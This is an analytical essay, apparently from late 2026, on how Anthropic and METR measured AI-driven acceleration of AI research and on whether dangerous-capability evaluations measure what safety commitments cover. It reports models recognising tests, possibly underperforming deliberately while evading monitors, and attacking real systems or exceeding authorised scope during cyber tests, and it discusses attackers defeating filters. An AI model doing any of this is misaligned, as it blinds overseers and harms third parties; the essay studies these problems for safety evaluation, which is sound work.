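Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In May, a review by METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, largely because of its staff survey. The survey had a small sample, coarse answer options and questionable framing, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate the work.

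Much of the remaining evidence was private. Besides the survey, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had evidence from its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a key field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had had to rely on the original report alone.

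By August, Anthropic was less confident. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company saw signs of acceleration in automated research but was not slowing development broadly. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems. The public Risk Report said AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

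Anthropic's private report was more equivocal, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

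METR had the stronger argument. Readers of the public report could not have told whether the estimate was 1.97 or 1.2, and none of Anthropic's indicators was precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's policy also promises that Risk Reports will be "direct, candid, and informative". The public wording was accurate, though, and Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high gives that wording some support.

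The August comparison left out part of the threshold too. According to Benzinga, Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI. Version 3.4 also requires a comparison with the fastest earlier rate, and its threshold applies to progress in AI capabilities, which can speed up much less than research does.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published two documents based on much closer access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on them at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR did not have unrestricted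 access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The answer depended a good deal on the analysis, as the figures in Bot Mutiny's and Brinsa's accounts show.

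| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Slope of AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same slope under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same index with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| One leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's progress look smaller by comparison. These explanations imply opposite errors, so the 1.4 can't simply be averaged with the 1.9.

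*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including recent unreleased models also raised the estimate to about 1.9, from the 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. With public models alone, Mowshowitz writes, one could argue that progress jumped once, when the Mythos models arrived, and otherwise continued at its old rate. A single jump can steepen a line fitted to one year of data, but it gives no reason to expect acceleration to continue. The internal models, which outsiders can't test, make that explanation much less plausible.

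METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had influenced the first part of it, in late 2025. Money could still be one of those factors. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd points out that higher revenue gives AI companies more to spend on compute, and some of that could pay for experiments as well as larger training runs.

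The second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), returned to the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give notice before automated research becomes dangerous.

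Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's documents, and said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. METR warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing it would have let outsiders debate those interpretations, but might not have settled which was right.

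### The November determination

In the same week as METR's documents, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded from METR's public report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed it.

Anthropic announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. The next day, in an amended filing, it declared the threshold met. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models. Because the policy counts an expected doubling, Anthropic could hold both that progress had not yet doubled and that the threshold was met. It never had to state that its August wording was wrong.

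Meeting the threshold has few automatic consequences. GovAI summarises the commitment in version 3.0 as a promise to pursue the relevant goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and version 3.4 keeps this approach. Anthropic is to complete ambitious security research projects, gather and analyse logs of all critical AI development work, assess its models' alignment systematically, and have internal red-teaming that outperforms its bounty participants. It had already announced in October that it had met the red-teaming goal. It must also publish Risk Reports on all this work, with review by at least one outside expert party.

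The policy contains no general duty to pause at this point. Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain competitive situations, for example when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Version 2.2 was firmer because its upper threshold required, at a minimum, security that could protect model weights from state-level thieves. Anthropic now lists comparable protection among its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone.

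Anthropic did more in November than this part of the policy required. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay dated 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This wait directly affects the process the threshold describes, because it postpones when a new model can help build the next one.

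### The threshold as a GQM graph

GQM can show where the disagreement came from. The measurement goal would be to analyse AI development (object) to evaluate (purpose) its rate of progress and AI's contribution to it (focus). The viewpoint would be that of Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve its Risk Reports, and the context would be Anthropic since October 2025. The graph below is a reconstruction, because neither Anthropic nor METR set out the problem in this form.

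| Question | Metric | Answer in November | What the policy leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast are capabilities improving? | Slope of a capability index | About 1.9 times the earlier rate | Which index, and whose models |
| How fast did they improve without significant help from AI? | Fastest slope over three generations of models | METR used March 2024 to October 2025 | Which dates, and how much help is "significant" |
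| How fast would they improve now without AI? | An estimate, since nobody can observe this | Perhaps 1.2 times the earlier rate, if METR's 80% is right | How to make the estimate |
| How much of the speed-up comes from AI? | Share of the acceleration | Perhaps 80% | How much counts as "substantially" |
| Will progress accelerate further? | Forecasts and signs of bottlenecks | METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year | How probable "likely" is |

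Small changes to the baseline would change the conclusion. If the fastest stretch before October 2025 was 20% faster than the average for the period, a speed-up of 1.9 over the average is about 1.6 over the fastest stretch. But if AI already helped significantly in 2025, the baseline includes some of the effect that Anthropic wants to measure, and the true speed-up is larger than measured.

The table's figure of 1.2 assumes that progress has gone from 1 to 2 and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase, which leaves 0.2 for other causes. Progress is then twice as fast as before but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, so it fails one of the policy's two comparisons. To pass both with the same 80% share, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate. Someone who thinks progress would have slowed down without AI gets a higher ratio and can reasonably conclude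 that it passes both. METR's finding that AI is the main cause therefore doesn't settle whether Anthropic met the condition.

The policy is also unclear about whose progress counts. It refers to Anthropic's own models for the route that involves replacing staff, but to "AI aggregate capabilities" for the acceleration route. An analyst who includes other developers' models gets 1.4, and one who leaves them out gets 1.9. METR also asked in its review whether a particular set of models had crossed the threshold in July, but a rate of progress describes a series of models over time, not any single model.

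The policy doesn't explain how to combine the indicators. By November they included saturated task tests, index slopes above and below 1.5, a leading indicator at 1.97 and staff reports of 12-fold gains in their own speed. Anthropic would have had an interpretation model if it had decided in advance to use the index slope to determine whether progress had doubled, and surveys and usage data to help judge the cause. Instead, the policy relies on what Anthropic "determines", and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about the wording.

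The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so when Anthropic should act also depends on how it treats the uncertainty. If it waited until the whole interval was above 2, it would need a central estimate of about 2.5, assuming the interval kept the same proportions. If it acted as soon as any part of the interval was above 2, a central estimate of about 1.4 would be enough. Both rules are defensible, and they could lead to action many months apart. Under Version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. By that standard, an estimate of 1.97 in August would have been ample reason to act.

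### Was the commitment kept?

Anthropic has a good defence. Its policy allowed it to act on expected progress, and an early warning is most useful before the event. Its own terms required outside review of the August report only if it concluded that the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic invited METR to review the report anyway, with access to internal data that METR called unprecedented and freedom to publish its disagreement. The threshold was declared met five days later. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that information about the technology's risks has come mainly from AI companies, so this review was an improvement.

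Having a number also helped, because both sides knew that the comparison was with 2, so METR could calculate 1.97 from Anthropic's figures and object to the public wording. But having a number did not settle when Anthropic had to act. METR thought the threshold had plausibly been crossed by July, while Anthropic made its declaration in November, almost four months later, and the wording of the policy supports either date.

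A declaration based on expectation is also difficult to test. In GQM+Strategies terms, it rests on the assumption that future models will improve at double the old rate, which Anthropic could check by publishing the index for those models as it trains them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes public metrics covering how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. The company also plans to embed outside evaluators to monitor these metrics. None of the three measures the rate of progress itself. The share of research that AI performs would help show whether AI caused any acceleration, although AI could do most of the work without doubling the pace.

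## Do the evaluations measure what the commitments are about?

Anthropic and METR had years of scores to debate when they measured the pace of AI progress. But a developer that has promised to keep its models from giving serious help with biological weapons can't measure that help directly, because testers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon. Testers instead measure something safer and infer the danger from it.

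That inference depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what its users say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for properties that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies it to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare models. Under the paper's definition, validity depends on how well a score supports a particular claim, so the same biology score could be good evidence that a model knows virology but poor evidence that it could guide a novice through laboratory work.

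### From serious help to a score

Bean and colleagues distinguish between the property being measured, the tasks that stand for it, the score, and the claim based on the score. The table, which is a reconstruction, applies these distinctions to two ways of testing the same commitment. No developer has published its tests in this form.

| Step | Set of biology questions | Trial with novices |
|---|---|---|
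| Property | Serious help with a biological weapon | The same |
| Tasks | Written questions about laboratory methods | A harmless laboratory task that needs some of the same skills |
| Score | Share of questions the model answers correctly | Difference in success between people with the model and people without it |
| Claim | A model above a certain score knows enough to help | The model would help real attackers about as much as it helped the participants |

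Developers rely heavily on question sets. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for example, lists tests on laboratory protocols, troubleshooting, virology and knowledge relevant to biological risk. These tests are inexpensive, and a developer can repeat them on every new model.

A trial is closer to the commitment because it includes the novices' own mistakes and shows what they could have done without the model. But trials are slow, and small ones give imprecise results. If successes rise from 2 in 100 novices to 6 in 100, as in the earlier example, the 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from about −1 to 9 percentage points, so the model may have made no difference. Researchers would need about 370 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size.

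### Questions that leave out the laboratory

A question set can't represent serious help with a weapon if it covers only the parts of the work that are easy to write down. Question writers tend to prefer questions with a definite answer because a computer can mark them, and such questions tend to test facts and published methods rather than practical skills, such as noticing that an experiment has started to go wrong.

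Bean and colleagues found this kind of gap in most of the benchmarks they studied. They searched 46,114 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 27% relied at least partly on data that was easy to get. Only 53% of the articles gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting.

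One of their examples is a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners select questions with numbers that are easy to work with on paper. Because of that selection, a model's score doesn't predict how well it handles larger numbers, even though nothing is wrong with any single question.

The percentages are rough. When two experts reviewed the same article, their agreement scored only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The articles also date from 2024 or earlier and describe academic benchmarks, while the tests behind a safety framework are often private. Still, the reviewers would have to be wrong about a great many articles for real-world tasks to be common.

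Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and concluded that scores for both ability and safety can improve while the property they are meant to measure remains uncertain. This is weaker confirmation than it looks because part of their argument about validity comes from Bean and colleagues. They also point out that a test can produce the same score every time and still miss much of what it should cover.

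OpenAI has begun to use tasks that resemble research more closely. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three. In the first, a model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics, which it can't have memorised. The second measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out, using harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones. The third requires the model to devise new methods in computational biology, because creativity might open dangerous lines of research that nobody has anticipated. OpenAI believes high performance combined with novelty is "a useful proxy" for that creativity.

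Anyone building a grid for the biological commitment would have to write down a similar belief as an assumption, such as "the questions cover the skills that a weapon-maker needs". A biologist could then object to it, but the grid would not show how wrong the assumption was.

### Scores that depend on the testers' effort

Even well-chosen tasks give a misleading score if the testers don't bring out the model's full ability. The score depends heavily on the harness, the software that feeds tasks to a model and manages its memory. Willison reports two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar environments that a model has to learn to solve. The model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's default harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, which preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

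A developer with a pass mark of 80% would have reached opposite conclusions from these two runs. The lower-scoring run cost more, about $26,000 against $19,000, so a larger budget alone doesn't prevent the problem. When a test measures a dangerous ability, a score that is too low makes the model look safer than it is. Attackers may also have months to find a better way of using a model that testers examined for a few days.

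Refusals have a similar effect, because a model that declines to answer a biology question may still know the answer. OpenAI therefore counts refusals in its biology tests as correct answers and treats the result as an upper limit. A trial with novices may also find little benefit if the participants get only one afternoon to learn how to use the model, or if they use a version with all its filters running, even though a patient attacker would benefit greatly.

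The context part of a GQM measurement goal can specify the harness and the time allowed. GQM also encourages its users to ask what else might explain a result. In the productivity example, that meant asking about the programmers' experience. For a biology test, it would mean asking how skilfully the testers used the model. A grid with only the default ARC-AGI-3 score would have looked complete, but including both scores would have exposed the gap at once.

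### When every model gets full marks

Saturation, in which scores bunch at the top of the scale, is common. Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 widely used benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29, according to Ulurmak and Kurban's summary of the study. The rate was 43% for benchmarks less than two years old and 55% for those more than five years old, a difference that chance could explain.

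Tests that experts build specifically for dangerous abilities can saturate quickly too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in for attackers. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models solved it with their safeguards switched off. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra needed five hours, although AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

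Zero Energy still produced useful evidence, although it can no longer rank the models that pass it. Breaking into a carefully designed network is close to what a commitment about cyber attacks covers, so a model that succeeds is clearly dangerous without safeguards.

Saturation is a bigger problem for a set of biology questions that is easier than the tasks the threshold describes. As with Anthropic's task tests for automated research, low scores suggest that models are below the threshold, but scores of 95% don't show whether they can guide a novice.

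Developers respond by replacing the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, up from 78.5% for the previous model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company then built a version for June to August 2026, partly because models might have encountered the older flaws. But changing tests makes it harder to compare results over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that readers generally shouldn't compare its safety scores directly with those in earlier cards, because the policies, graders and datasets change.

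A grid would expose saturation more reliably than the other failures, because saturation is visible in the scores themselves. An interpretation model only needs a branch that treats a score near the top as inconclusive about the threshold and calls for a harder test. The grid would need frequent revision. OpenAI published its system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 less than eleven weeks apart, so an annual review would come several models too late.

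### Models that recognise a test

*‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it otherwise would, or deliberately do worse to conceal an ability. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for a broader pattern, in which a model reasons about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario.

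Recognising a test does seem to affect how a model behaves. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker describes an experiment in which researchers removed a model's reasoning about being in a test, and covert behaviour then increased. This suggests that the model had been behaving better partly because it thought it was being tested.

In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR accepted the report's main conclusion, that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was. It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without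 a major incident.

The problem has probably grown since then. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI reported in its November system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Counting these signs also raises a validity problem, because testers usually look for them in a model's written reasoning. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised it to stress that its measure of metagaming covers only written reasoning. If a later model recognised just as many tests but mentioned this less often in its written reasoning, the count would fall.

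Biology scores are open to the same doubt. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests, and Mowshowitz worries that it might have underperformed deliberately. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without its monitors noticing, but in tests that pushed the model to evade them. That result is not evidence that any model has used this ability to hide what it knows about biology. A small drop could easily be chance, but the score alone does not show whether the model underperformed deliberately.

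Testers can make the scenarios more realistic. Anthropic tried this on ten models by adding specific names and places, removing wording that implied nobody was watching, and making the opportunities for misbehaviour subtler. Fewer clues that a scenario is a test should help, but researchers still can't be sure that a model hasn't detected the test just because its output doesn't mention it.

A grid could include the assumption that models behave the same way in tests as they do in use. Nothing inside the test can contradict this assumption, so the grid would show that it was false only if it also included a measurement from outside the test. METR's point about the minor misbehaviour relies on such a measurement, because it compares what the assessment found with what else people knew about the model. Developers can accept learning from such mismatches when the misbehaviour is minor, but in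 the case of a biological weapon they would be learning from the disaster that the test was meant to prevent.

### One right answer and sixteen

Most benchmark scores are the share of questions a model answers correctly on a single try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) show how much information such a score can leave out. They wrote simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped them into 136 families of four close variants. They asked each of 18 models all 544 questions six times.

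The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated a stricter score, the chance that a model gets all four variants right four times each, which requires sixteen correct answers. The same five models averaged 86% on that score.

Suppose a model gets a question right in five of six attempts, so its single-try score is 83%. If four of those six attempts are drawn at random, at least one is certain to be right, but the probability that all four are right is only 33%, because 5 of the 15 possible selections leave out the wrong answer. The strict score for a family of four questions is the product of each question's probability that all four attempts are right.

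If the best models' errors were spread at random, a 97% single-try score would give about a 61% chance of sixteen correct answers in a row. The actual figure is 86%, so the errors must be concentrated in certain questions. Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved visual perception, and users who knew which kinds of question cause trouble could avoid those questions.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a selected group had failed, so these figures don't describe how reliable models are at easy tasks in general. People didn't find all of the questions easy either. Individual volunteers answered about 91% of the original questions correctly. No volunteer answered the same question more than once, so no human figure is comparable to the 86%.

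For weapons assistance, the right score depends on who is using the model. An expert can ask the same question four times and recognise the best answer, so the relevant score is the chance that at least one answer is good. A novice may be unable to tell which answers are wrong. If a procedure depended on twenty answers, each with an independent 97% chance of being correct, a novice who trusted them all would have only about a 54% chance of having no errors. A single-try score therefore understates the model's help to an expert and may overstate its help to a novice. A trial with novices avoids this problem because the model's mistakes affect the participants' results.

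GQM should prevent this failure if its users follow the steps in order. Someone who first writes down that the goal concerns novices, and then asks how often a novice would get everything right, is unlikely to choose a single-try average. Testers who start with a standard benchmark and then look for a purpose could easily miss the difference.

### A test environment that was connected to the internet

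In the summer of 2026, models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also refers to incidents involving OpenAI, Meta and AISI's own testing, and notes that the models were instructed only to complete an evaluation.

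Anyone drawing up a grid for these tests would probably have listed the test environment's isolation as a context factor, since everyone involved took it as fact. That would have made the mistake harder to find, because users of GQM+Strategies are expected to investigate their assumptions but treat context factors as settled. Listing the isolation as an assumption would have given somebody a reason to test it, for instance by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment before each run.

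The false statement also affects what the results mean. The tests may still have measured hacking ability well, because the models did get into the systems. But the results are ambiguous about whether models respect limits, because the testers had told the models that the company was imaginary when it was real. Breaking into a company that one has been told is imaginary is different from breaking into one known to be real.

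### Checking one measure against another

Users of GQM+Strategies record their assumptions about validity, but the method has no step for testing them. They choose each metric by reasoning about what would answer the question, and the method does not require them to check it against a second measure of the same property. Mandić and colleagues could therefore use complaints to measure customer satisfaction without having to survey customers.

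Basili might answer that the method already allows for such tests. Under its interpretation model, users question their assumptions whenever a lower goal succeeds and the goal above it fails, as when ABC's releases are good but its profits are poor. They could review every metric in the fifth phase of the cycle, the analysis of results, and replace the bad ones in the sixth.

This reply is fair for a company like ABC, which learns its profits every year. But detecting a bad assumption this way requires a result for the higher-level goal, and a safety grid usually has no result for its top goal until after a disaster.

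A developer could avoid this problem by putting a trial between the question set and the top goal, then checking the results of the trial and the question set against each other.

| | Novices do clearly better with the model | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| High score on the questions | The results fit the assumption that the questions measure useful help | Novices can't use what the model knows, or the trial was too small or too brief |
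| Low score on the questions | The questions miss something that matters, so a low score is no reassurance | The results fit the assumption, as far as the trial can show |

One trial would give little evidence that scores on the questions predict trial results. If scores and trial results rose together across five models, the developer would have better grounds for relying on the questions between trials. But five trials would need about 3,700 people at the group sizes calculated earlier, and the relationship might not hold for a sixth model with different strengths.

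*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two easier checks that social scientists have used for decades. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity). Those scores should also agree with one another more closely than they agree with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). If a biology question set ranked models in exactly the same order as a law exam, it would probably be measuring general ability.

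A convergent check can reveal disagreement between tests, as happened when OpenAI and AISI each compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, and Astra never did. AISI ran its own simulated cyber tests, with the filters that block such activity switched off, and found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than Sol.

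Both results could be correct, because the scenarios differed and a model might respect the limits of its task in one kind of test and ignore them in another. If so, neither test shows that Astra generally respects those limits better, or worse, than Sol does. OpenAI acknowledges part of this in the revised system card, writing that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

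A grid containing only OpenAI's test would have shown the goal as met, and one containing only AISI's would have shown a setback. In either case, the grid's builders would have followed GQM+Strategies correctly. To discover the conflict, they would have had to add a rule that the method lacks. For every metric that supports a safety claim, the rule would require them to name a second measure that could contradict it and to say beforehand what happens if it does.

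## Can test results be added up into a verdict on catastrophic risk?

Even if every metric in a developer's grid measured what it should, someone would still have to use those metrics to judge the chance of mass death. In GQM+Strategies, people make such judgements using an interpretation model. This works for a business because the business keeps learning whether it met its top goal.

ABC's managers, for example, see its profit every year. Suppose they start out 50% confident that adding functions raises profit. They expect to reach their profit target in 80% of years if they are right and in 30% if they are wrong. After three years of good releases and missed targets, their confidence should drop to about 2%.

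Suppose an AI developer is 50% confident that its safeguards hold the chance of a catastrophe to 0.1% a year, and thinks the chance is otherwise 1% a year. After three years without a catastrophe, its confidence should rise to just under 51%.

### The missing row

The table adapts ABC's two-by-two table to a developer that wants to prevent AI-assisted weapons attacks and has chosen to filter its models.

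| | Filter goal met | Filter goal missed |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | The strategy is sound, or the developer was lucky | Something other than the filters prevented an attack, or the developer was lucky |
| Catastrophe | An assumption was wrong, or filtering was the wrong strategy | The filters were too weak; filtering may still be the right strategy |

The developer cannot use the bottom row, which ABC relied on to discover mistakes in its reasoning, because nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out which cell applies. The top row remains but is much less informative than it was for ABC. A profit without the planned functions is surprising enough to investigate, whereas a year without a catastrophe is expected whatever state the filters are in. The developer therefore learns nothing from looking at the top goal and still knows only which column it is in.

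Smaller failures can partly replace the missing row. Stelling and colleagues note that older high-risk industries learned their safety practices from accidents, and that irreversible harms from AI would remove this feedback. Less severe incidents still provide some. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, Axios reported. But using incidents this way requires another assumption, about how they relate to catastrophes. A model that breaks into a real company while believing it is in a simulation has behaved recklessly, but this is only weak evidence about whether it would deliberately sabotage its developer.

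### What a thousand clean trials can show

A developer that can't observe catastrophes can at least run many trials and count failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n trials pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or roughly 3/n.

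With 1,000 trials and no failures, the bound is 0.3%. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but a rate of 0.3% would produce no failures one time in twenty. A developer that wants 99.9% confidence has to use 6.9/n instead, which gives 0.69%. A single failure in the 1,000 trials would raise the 95% bound to about 0.47%.

These results are good for a small product but poor for a model with millions of users. At a failure rate of 0.3%, 10 million requests like the ones in the trials would produce about 30,000 failures. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than one in 10 million, the developer would need 30 million trials without a failure.

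The bound looks better if the trials represent only dangerous requests and such requests are rare. Suppose 1 in 100,000 of the 10 million requests is a serious attempt to get help with a weapon. That makes 100 attempts, and a failure rate of 0.3% would give about a 26% chance that at least one succeeds. But the developer has to get the figure of 100 from elsewhere, because its trials don't measure how many people will make such attempts.

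### Attackers who choose their attempts

All of this assumes that real requests are drawn from the same population as the trials. Attackers break that assumption because they look for requests that work.

Suppose there are a million ways to phrase a dangerous request and 500 of them get past the filters. A tester who tries 1,000 phrasings at random has about a 61% chance of finding none that work, and would then report an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate. An attacker who finds one of the 500 can reuse it with a success rate close to 100%, and can share it with others. The tester's bound is correct for the average phrasing, so it doesn't limit the success rate of an attacker who already has one that works.

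Real attackers also learn from their failures and try again. Bengio and colleagues report that prompt injection succeeded about half the time within ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a rate of only 7% per attempt would produce that result, so persistence can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. They also cite a study that crowd-sourced such attacks and recorded more than 60,000 successful ones, so attackers evidently have many phrasings to choose from.

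Developers hope to make up for weak safeguards by layering them, an approach called defence-in-depth. If three filters each miss 1 request in 100 and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss only 1 in a million. But attackers have reason to search for a disguise that fools all three, and if 1 request in 1,000 uses one, all three will miss at least 1 in 1,000, a thousand times as many.

A developer can still use the 3/n bound if it counts attackers instead of attempts. It could hire 100 independent expert teams and give each a month to break the filters by any means. If none succeeded, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that no more than about 3% of such teams would. This method accounts for attackers who choose their own approach and keep trying, because each team's whole campaign counts as one trial. But the test is expensive, and the result is not very reassuring. If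 50 equally capable groups attacked the model in earnest, a 3% success rate would give them about a 78% chance of at least one success.

Misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, creates the same difficulty without an outside attacker. A misaligned model could behave well until it had an important opportunity to pursue those aims, and models often recognise when they are being tested. Its behaviour in tests would then not be a random sample of its behaviour overall, just as the tester's phrasings were not a random sample of the attacker's.

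### An argument in eight claims

When trials can't bound a risk, a developer can try to argue in a safety case that the risk is acceptable, linking that conclusion to evidence through intermediate claims. Stelling and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument that AI safety cases typically use: that the model can't do the harmful thing (inability), that safeguards would prevent harm even if it could (control), and that it is unlikely to try (alignment).

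Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report uses all three in its section on misalignment, which closely resembles a safety case. The section covers the danger that a model with access to an organisation's systems could tamper with them, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that leads to serious harm later, for example by altering the results of safety research. The argument mainly concerns Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2.

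Anthropic divides the argument into eight numbered claims, most of which express a likelihood in words. Five of them deal with three kinds of misalignment.

| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful it is | Whether Anthropic would prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
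| Unknown, severe and dependent on context | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour in a wide range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment only in some. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe, and Claim 8 is that the risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low.

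Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's methods for overseeing them. Much of the rest of the argument depends on this claim. Anthropic has found no severe pervasive misalignment, but this is evidence of its absence only if Anthropic would have caught a misaligned model.

Anthropic combines four subclaims to support Claim 3, that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and each subclaim is weaker than Claim 3 itself. It argues that experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately bad training and the training processes it actually used each make it "somewhat unlikely".

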